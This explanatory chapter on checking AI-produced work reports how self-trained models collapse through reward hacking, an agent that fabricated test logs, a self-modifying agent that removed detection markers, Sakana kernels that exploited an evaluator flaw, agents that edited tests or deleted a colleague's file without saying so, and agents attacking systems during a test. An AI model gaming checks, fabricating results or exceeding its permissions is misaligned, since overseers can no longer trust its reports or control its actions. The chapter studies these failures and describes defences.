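Sometimes the Lean version faithfully translates an original that is wrong. Erdős problem 728 asks about whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $a!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $a$. The version first written in Lean required $a$ and $b$ to be greater than $\varepsilon n$, and $a+b$ to be greater than $n+C\log n$, for any positive constants $\varepsilon$ and $C$. The values $a=2$, $b=3$ and $n=1$ work whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 2, because $2!\,3!=12$ divides $1!\,4!=24$ and, since $\log 1=0$, the last condition becomes $5>1$. Larger consecutive values of $a$ and $b$, with $n$ still 1, settle the remaining cases, so a prover could have appeared to solve an open Erdős problem with a few lines of arithmetic.

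The written source left out an upper limit on $a+b$ and the requirement that $\varepsilon$ be small. With the limit added, $n=1$ no longer works and the problem becomes hard. In January 2026, Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls the problem the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by an AI system, with no earlier solution found.

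A mistranslation can make a statement either too easy or impossible to prove. *Formal Conjectures* audited the 100 statements from the test above and found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Seven were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four couldn't be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could have given a system undeserved credit, but even a small chance of such an error matters when checking a single important theorem.

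One safeguard is to have other people write the statement before anyone has a proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes, so the agents could not adjust the question to fit their answer. Mathematicians could also inspect the statement without reading the proof. The statement makes clear that OpenAI proved a breakdown under a smooth outside force, which is a different theorem from a breakdown with no outside force.

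A prover can also help test a translation. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* add and prove small facts that should follow from each new definition, such as that a familiar example satisfies it. The odd-coefficient definition would have failed this test with $3x+5$. The project also regularly runs AlphaProof on its open problems, trying to prove and to disprove each one. When AlphaProof succeeds, the cause is usually a mistranslation, so a person inspects the statement before anyone announces a discovery.

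Even a careful comparison with the source doesn't reveal some errors. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as stated on Bloom's website, which had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers. But the wording in that paper was flawed, which Feng and colleagues learned only by consulting outside experts.

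## Training a model on its own verdicts or on executed results

In the cases described so far, a wrong verdict usually spoils one piece of work. When a developer trains the model on the verdicts, as with DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer, a wrong verdict also changes how the model answers later questions. If the model issues the verdicts itself, the training changes its later verdicts too, so errors can accumulate.

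A common method of reinforcement learning has the model answer a question several times, gives each answer a reward and compares that reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so the two right answers become more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. The calculation is the same whether the reward comes from an answer key, running a program or the model's own verdict.

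### When a model can learn from its own judgment

A model can learn from its own judgment only if it recognises good answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this generation-verification gap by filtering a model's answers through its own check:

$$\text{gap}=J_{\text{kept}}-J_{\text{all}}$$

Here $J_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all the model's answers that are right, and $J_{\text{kept}}$ is the share that are right among the answers it accepts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its check passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. By the formula in the first section, 60% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 20 points. If the check passes right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero.

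Training a model on the answers that a check accepts helps under three conditions. The answers to a question have to vary in quality, the check has to distinguish better answers from worse ones, and the trained model has to produce answers like the accepted ones.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models that are now at least two years old. On maths problems, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one. Among larger models, the gap grew with the computing power used in their original training, when measured as a share of the possible improvement. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either, and on trivia questions the gap stayed below one point for all four sizes of Qwen-2, although the largest answered 41% correctly.

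The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% of four-by-four sudokus and had a gap of 17 points. The three smaller models had essentially no gap and couldn't check a sudoku, although a program can do so easily.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers to school maths problems that the models had generated and accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The 7B model became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to produce a correct answer at least once in many attempts, probably because it had stopped producing rare correct answers that its check wrongly rejected.

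### Absolute Zero: practice problems marked by an interpreter

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write coding problems and solve them, and used a Python interpreter to check its work. They supplied no human-written problems or answers, and the only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Each task has a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, turning `[1, 2, 3]` into 12. The model practises three kinds of reasoning:

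- In deduction, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. `[6]` is as good an answer as `[1, 2, 3]`, because the interpreter runs the program on the model's input and compares only the output.
- In induction, it gets some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter also tests the program on pairs that the model hasn't seen.

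The interpreter runs the proposed program before the task counts as valid. The program must return something without an error, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output on two runs, and that output is then used as the correct answer.

The model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. For setting a task, it earns a reward that depends on the share $s$ of its own attempts that succeed:

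$$r_{\text{set}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the model tries a task eight times, the reward for that task is 0 when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, 0.5 when four succeed, and 0.875 when one succeeds. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

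The table compares the results with those from training on problems people had collected. The scores are average percentages on three coding tests and six maths tests.

| Starting model | Training | Code | Maths | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
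| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The 50.4% average was the highest among the 7B models compared. It is partly due to the coding model that Absolute Zero started from, since training on the 57,000 maths problems worked slightly better than Absolute Zero when both started from plain Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the maths tests have only 30 problems each, so small differences mean little. Still, both Absolute Zero models gained more than ten points in maths without training on any human-written maths problems.

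Larger coding models improved more: the 14B model gained 13.2 points, compared with 5.7 for the 3B model. Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on a collection of maths problems.

When Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained plain Qwen2.5-7B only to solve tasks, its average score was 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when they also trained it to set them. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from solving tasks and having the interpreter check the answers, rather than from learning to set better tasks.

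The interpreter doesn't check whether a program is useful. Suppose the model proposes the faulty `leave_days` function from the section on agents' own tests. The interpreter runs it on Monday and Friday, and the output, 4, becomes the right answer. That is correct for this exercise, where the question is only what the program returns. No user made a request, so the answer key can't contain a misreading of one, but the model also learns nothing about what people mean by "from Monday to Friday".

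Nothing also checks the description in an induction task, so a valid task can include a wrong description of its program. Two matching runs don't prove that a program always gives the same output. A program that gives a different output one time in a hundred would pass that test about 98% of the time.

The reward also doesn't depend on the reasoning behind an answer. The Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao, Wu and colleagues say that such training still needs oversight.

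*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) later extended this kind of practice to real software. One model plants bugs in existing projects and learns to repair them, and its failed repairs become new, harder bugs. This model did better than one that only practised repairing bugs from earlier rounds, so a steady supply of new problems seems to matter. Training the task-setter added little in Absolute Zero, but the untrained setter there still produced new tasks.

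*SWE-growth* (2026) uses separate models to plant and repair bugs, and keeps only the bugs that pass checks run on the code. The method relies on some human work, because the bug-planting model learns from problems that developers have already fixed, along with their patches and tests.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Many answers can't be checked by running code. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model for matching its own most common answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each maths problem 32 times, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

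At first, this worked about as well as training with an answer key. The model roughly doubled its average score on three competition tests that it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, its best score matched that of a model trained with the answer key. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the score from answer-key training.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. If a model gives one answer to everything, its answers always agree with each other, so it gets the highest possible reward.

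*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer was 1.

### A question with a wrong majority

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six answers give the same wrong number, three give the right number, and one gives a different wrong number. The majority reward gives 1 to each of the six matching wrong answers and 0 to each of the three right ones.

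Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, which are its share divided by the share of the other answers. The table compares rewarding the majority answer with rewarding the answer that matches an answer key.

| Rounds of training | Majority reward: shared wrong answer | Majority reward: right answer | Answer key: shared wrong answer | Answer key: right answer |
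|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 19% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 86% | 11% | 32% | 63% |
| 3 | 92% | 6% | 19% | 77% |

Under the majority reward, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.92 while accuracy falls from 30% to 6%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

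Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that when a model usually picks the wrong answer, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win a majority vote. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the wrong one 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins about 88% of the time with 33 samples and about 98% of the time with 101.

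The majority answer is wrong more often as questions get harder, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science questions tested.

### How the same answer spreads to every question

The table shows how one answer takes over one question, but not why a model would answer "1" to everything. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model would improve on questions where the majority answer was right and get worse on those where it was wrong. Its final accuracy would be about the same as that of its original majority votes.

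But the questions share one set of model weights, so a change made for one question affects the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models two competing effects of this training. The model settles on a separate answer to each question, but does so more slowly when there are more questions. Meanwhile, a shared tendency, such as a slight preference for "1", grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of questions. With enough questions, the shared tendency takes over before the model settles on separate answers. In experiments on a small model, removing the shared part of the updates prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

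When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of one competition, it settled on one answer per problem and then stopped changing, without losing accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small datasets prevent collapse, while models trained longer on larger datasets improve at first and later collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training near the peak, which they found by testing the model on problems with known answers, equal to 1% of the DAPO set. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. The third was to take the majority answers once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. Some of those answers are wrong, but the model can no longer get a high reward by answering "1" to every problem, and training stayed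 stable with similar accuracy.

### Evidence in favour of internal rewards

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers, by rewarding responses that matched the model's own majority answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score fell slightly on graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, its progress was close to that of a model trained on the true answers to the same test.

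At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from it and correctly earned 0.

The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal because it consists largely of wrong answers that received no reward. On most questions, the answers that training rewarded and strengthened were wrong. The protection also depends on the wrong answers being scattered. In the example where 60% of the answers agree on a wrong result, only one of the ten receives the correct reward.

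*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on whether the errors in the majority reward across whole batches of questions have something in common. If they don't, their effects on the model should largely cancel out; otherwise the effects add up, much as in Ding's account of collapse.

Another internal reward is confidence. For each word it writes, a model assigns a probability to every possible word. Intuitor, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards answers in which these probabilities are, on average, far from equal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B, trained only on maths problems.

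| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The confidence reward did slightly worse than the answer key on maths but better on code, possibly because it scores the whole text rather than only the final answer, which may encourage clearer reasoning.

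Rewarding confidence can also lead to reward hacking. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained learned within about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its confidence score rose and its accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current version of the model prevented this during their experiments.

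This is the opposite of the result with majority answers, where fixed labels were safer. A fixed label is one answer to one question, so extra text can't make a different answer match it, but a frozen confidence scorer rates any text, which gives the model many more ways to raise its score.

Training in self-assessment can also help a model solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The 7B model then averaged 38.4% on six maths tests, compared with 38.9% for a model trained to solve the problems, and wrote solutions about a quarter as long. Training models to solve problems improved their judging much less. Judging practice raised the 1.5B model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, while solving practice raised it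 only to 46.0%.

This isn't evidence for purely internal rewards, though, because an answer key decided whether each of the model's judgments was right.

### Does the model learn anything new?

The main objection to these results is that internal rewards only sharpen a model's existing knowledge. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward the responses it rates most highly. A model may have "hidden knowledge", meaning that it rates some good answers highly but seldom produces them. Training can make those answers common without adding outside information.

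Several results fit this account. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap closed within a few rounds, and correct answers that were already rare became rarer. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5B model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that internal rewards help untuned models early in training but do little for models that have already learned to follow instructions.

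The best evidence that TTRL does more than make each question's most common answer more common is its result on AMC, another set of competition problems. After training, the 1.5B model's single answers scored on average more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority vote. If training had only made the most common answers more common, the model could not have scored higher than that vote.

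That rules out a narrow version of sharpening, but the model may have learned a general habit that it already had in part, such as finishing its answers. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of the middle level, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words), with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71% of those problems. Many of the earlier answers probably ran until they hit the limit.

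Intuitor raised a 1.5B model's score on school maths from 0.2% to 71.1%, but the untrained model had mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given instructions in a chat format. However, Zuo and colleagues also report gains of about ten points for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, where answers could run to about 32,000 tokens, so unfinished answers are less likely to explain those gains.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* mentions that sharpening may also account for much of what answer keys achieve. If all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, an answer key scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. The advantage of the key is that it can strengthen a right answer even when most answers are wrong, as in the table with the 60% wrong majority.

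### Adding a few true answers

A small number of true answers can provide much of this advantage. *TraPO* (2025) combines questions with known answers and questions scored by the model's own verdicts, and nearly matches fully supervised training with 10% of the answers. It uses the known answers to help decide which of the model's verdicts to trust as rewards.

*GeoMin* (2026) learns how right and wrong attempts differ on labelled questions, then uses this to judge how reliable the model's own rewards are on unlabelled questions. With 10% of the answers, it did better than training with all of them. This result is surprising and worth checking on other models and tasks.

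Running code can replace some of the missing labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives an answer more weight in the vote when a tool supports its calculation, so a minority answer can win.

The central problem in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) is choosing which questions to label with true answers when the labelling budget is limited. Labelling the questions on which the model's answers disagree most would miss many of the harmful cases, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two warning signs that take little compute, the level of agreement in a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each word. Neither could identify the questions on which voting would do harm.

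## Programs improved by trial against a measured score

Developers can also use test results to improve an AI system without changing the model's weights. A model proposes a change to a program, a computer runs and scores the changed program, and the higher-scoring versions become the starting point for more changes. A search of this kind may produce thousands of versions. If a version scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the search will keep it and build on it, so the flaw can affect later versions too.

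### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version will do better. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding tasks.

Their first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a small Python program around it. The program gave the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round of the search then went as follows:

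1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be the parent.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at the coding tasks and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, and its score is the share it solves.
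5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Scoring takes a lot of resources, so weak agents got only a short test. On SWE-bench Verified, every agent attempted 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of these and ranked in the top two attempted another 140.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark gain is the better estimate, because picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours agents that happened to do well on them. The SWE-bench score is probably a little too high as well,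 because the agent was chosen partly by its results on the same tasks.

Most of the improvement still looks real. The search produced useful general tools, such as a way to replace one piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. It also added steps in which the agent makes several attempts and a model chooses the best. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agent found on SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it, compared with 14.2% for the original. The agent found on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%.

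Two comparison runs tested which parts of the system mattered. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so agents that had become better at coding never used that skill on the next version. Scores rose early, then levelled off. In the other, there was no archive and the system always modified its latest working version, so one bad change held back every version after it. The full system did better than both on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. However, a single run took about two weeks, so it is slow to repeat such comparisons often enough to rule out luck.

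The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents now make the modification procedure editable too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive whole family lines of agents are.

### Logs of tests that never ran

When the text of a run became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything. In a Django task, for example, it wrote a made-up log in which six tests all passed in 0.001 seconds, and explained what each test had verified and why it was normal for them to be so fast. Such a log looks like a grounded check, but nothing outside the model produced the result, so it is no better than self-assessment and may be worse, because a reader will trust it more.

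Zhang and colleagues tried to use the search to fix this. They marked the record of every real tool use, so if a marker appeared in text that Claude had written itself, the log was false. They then scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, based on whether it avoided false logs and used its tools properly.

Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by legitimate means, and another got a perfect 2 after only two changes. The perfect version had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector had nothing left to find, but the original problem remained. The archive keeps every edit, so people could read what had changed, but a system relying on the score alone would have ranked this version first.

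The edit looks like an ordinary tidying of the log format, and it may have been one, but the search keeps any change that raises the score, whatever its purpose. The agents never saw the detector's code, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden because cheating was more frequent when it was visible. However, the markers that the detector relied on were in code that the agents could edit.

### AlphaEvolve and results that others can check

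Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) applies a similar loop to algorithms instead of to the agent itself. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. Google's Gemini models then modify some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the database, and the selection preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

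The evaluator depends on the problem. When the goal is fast code, as with the encryption programs in that study, it compiles each candidate, checks that the code is correct and scores its performance. For many mathematical problems, each candidate program produces an object, and the evaluator checks whether it has the required properties.

One example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is six for circles in a plane, but nobody knows it in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an 11-dimensional arrangement of 593 spheres, which beat the record at the time. If every sphere has radius 1, a program can check the arrangement by confirming that all 593 centres are exactly 2 from the middle and that each of the 175,528 pairs of centres is at least 2 apart. Anyone can write that program without using Google's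 evaluator. If the arrangement passes in exact arithmetic, this proves that the kissing number is at least 593, though it could be higher.

According to BestHub's *DeepMind Introduces AlphaEvolve*, AlphaEvolve was tried on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

VentureBeat reported that, by the time of the announcement, Google had also used some of AlphaEvolve's algorithms in its data centres, chip design and AI training. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described them as deployed across critical parts of the company's infrastructure. This is good evidence that the code works, because a program that only scored well on its evaluator's tests would soon cause trouble in a working data centre. It is weaker evidence of how much the code saves, because Google measured the savings itself.

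Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting what the system rewarded. When a search returns a useless result with a high score, the user learns what the evaluator left out.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that looked much like AlphaEvolve. It used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations of AI models on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over the original versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

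People outside the company who tried the kernels soon found problems. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an examination of the kernels showed the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the flaw let a kernel avoid the check for correctness, so it could be very fast without giving the right answer.

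Sakana confirmed the flaw within days. It said evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox", in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real improvement closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels at most about twice as fast as the originals, rather than up to 100 times as fast.

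Even a rare flaw can ruin a search like this. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 gets past the correctness check without doing the work, and that these candidates appear far faster than any honest one. The chance that a search over $n$ candidates includes at least one of them is

$$1-0.999^n,$$

which is about 10% for 100 candidates and over 99% for 5,000. Since the search picks the fastest candidate, it will almost certainly pick a fake one. In the first section, retrying until something passed left the chance of a correct answer unchanged. Here a longer search makes the result less reliable, because the fakes also get the best scores. Sakana's public archive contains about 30,000 kernels.

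### How common reward hacking is

Sakana's kernels and the agent that removed the markers are both cases of reward hacking, in which a program or agent exploits the way its work is scored. The model in the last section that learned to answer "1" to nearly every problem is another. The faulty `leave_days` function is different because it passed a weak test without exploiting the scoring. Reward hacking can occur without a language model or any intention to deceive. In a 1998 case, an evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero.

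Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted such cases without having to judge each one. In *ImpossibleBench*, which includes that example, they changed the tests of existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that counts certain numbers and should return 2 for one input, while the altered test requires 3. No program can follow the instructions and pass, so any agent that passes has cheated. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to put the instructions first, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests.

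GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong expected value. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

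Small changes to the conditions had large effects on how often models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for a person cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

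These figures show what agents do when they cannot pass honestly, so they do not estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Some of the cases may also be misunderstandings, since a programmer who finds a test that contradicts a written request may reasonably suspect that the request is out of date. The strict prompt ruled out acting on that suspicion, but agents may learn in training that the tests are what count.

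A newer comparison uses tasks that an agent can complete honestly. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The rates below are the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
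| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The order of models with similar rates means little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

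Gray Swan also counts more kinds of behaviour as cheating than Zhong and colleagues do. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

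More capable models do not clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but the UK's AI Security Institute found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests. Its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model examined tried to cheat some of the time, and suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked another company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

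Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents and told some of them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before there was any shared work, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did the same. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. AlphaEvolve and similar searches also show the model earlier programs to build on. Vaid did not test such searches, but the result is a good reason to delete a cheat from the archive instead of just giving it a low score.

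### Hidden tests

An agent can't write code to fit a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate of successful cheating fell almost to zero. The agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find honest mistakes.

Hidden tests become less reliable when a search repeatedly reuses them. Even if the agent sees only its score, the search keeps the versions that happen to suit those particular tests, which probably explains much of the difference between 38.0% and 30.7% on Polyglot. A final test should therefore consist of tasks the search never used.

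Failing a hidden test also doesn't show that an agent cheated, since an ordinary bug can cause the same failure. This may be why Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that hidden tests added very little to their ability to detect reward hacking. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at detecting it in clear cases.

Such a judge has more difficulty with less clear cases. Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one SWE-bench task, the agent had to make Django prefer a new database setting to an outdated one, but the altered test required the opposite. The agent followed the test and described the result as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

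*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that software, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but it can't reveal loopholes that nobody knows about.

### Evidence the agent cannot change

The search could remove the markers because the agent's own code produced the evidence about the agent. The remedy is protected evidence, a record written by software that the agent doesn't control and stored where the agent can't edit it. If the machine that runs the commands also keeps the log, a made-up test result will have no matching entry in it. The verdict should also come from running a fresh copy of the tests, not from the agent's report that they passed.

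Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking its work. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempt either.

To protect the tests, Zhong and colleagues let agents read them but undid any changes before scoring. This preserved most of the benefit of having tests and worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing them. It did not stop agents from writing code that recognised a test. A protected log has a similar limit, because a reader can use it to confirm that the agent ran six tests, but not that they were the right ones.

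The scoring software can itself have faults, as Sakana's did. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that scoring must capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming, and it considers gaming an especially serious problem for agents because they can run code. Locking the agent out of the log and the tests doesn't prevent gaming if the program it submits can interfere with the scorer while running.

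### Running the result somewhere else

Sakana's error came to light because the company had published its kernels and other people could run them. Testing a system on other tasks can also expose errors. At the AI company Poolside, one training run raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin explain that they suspected reward hacking because other benchmarks showed no such jump. The task files contained the projects' version history, which can include the real fix.

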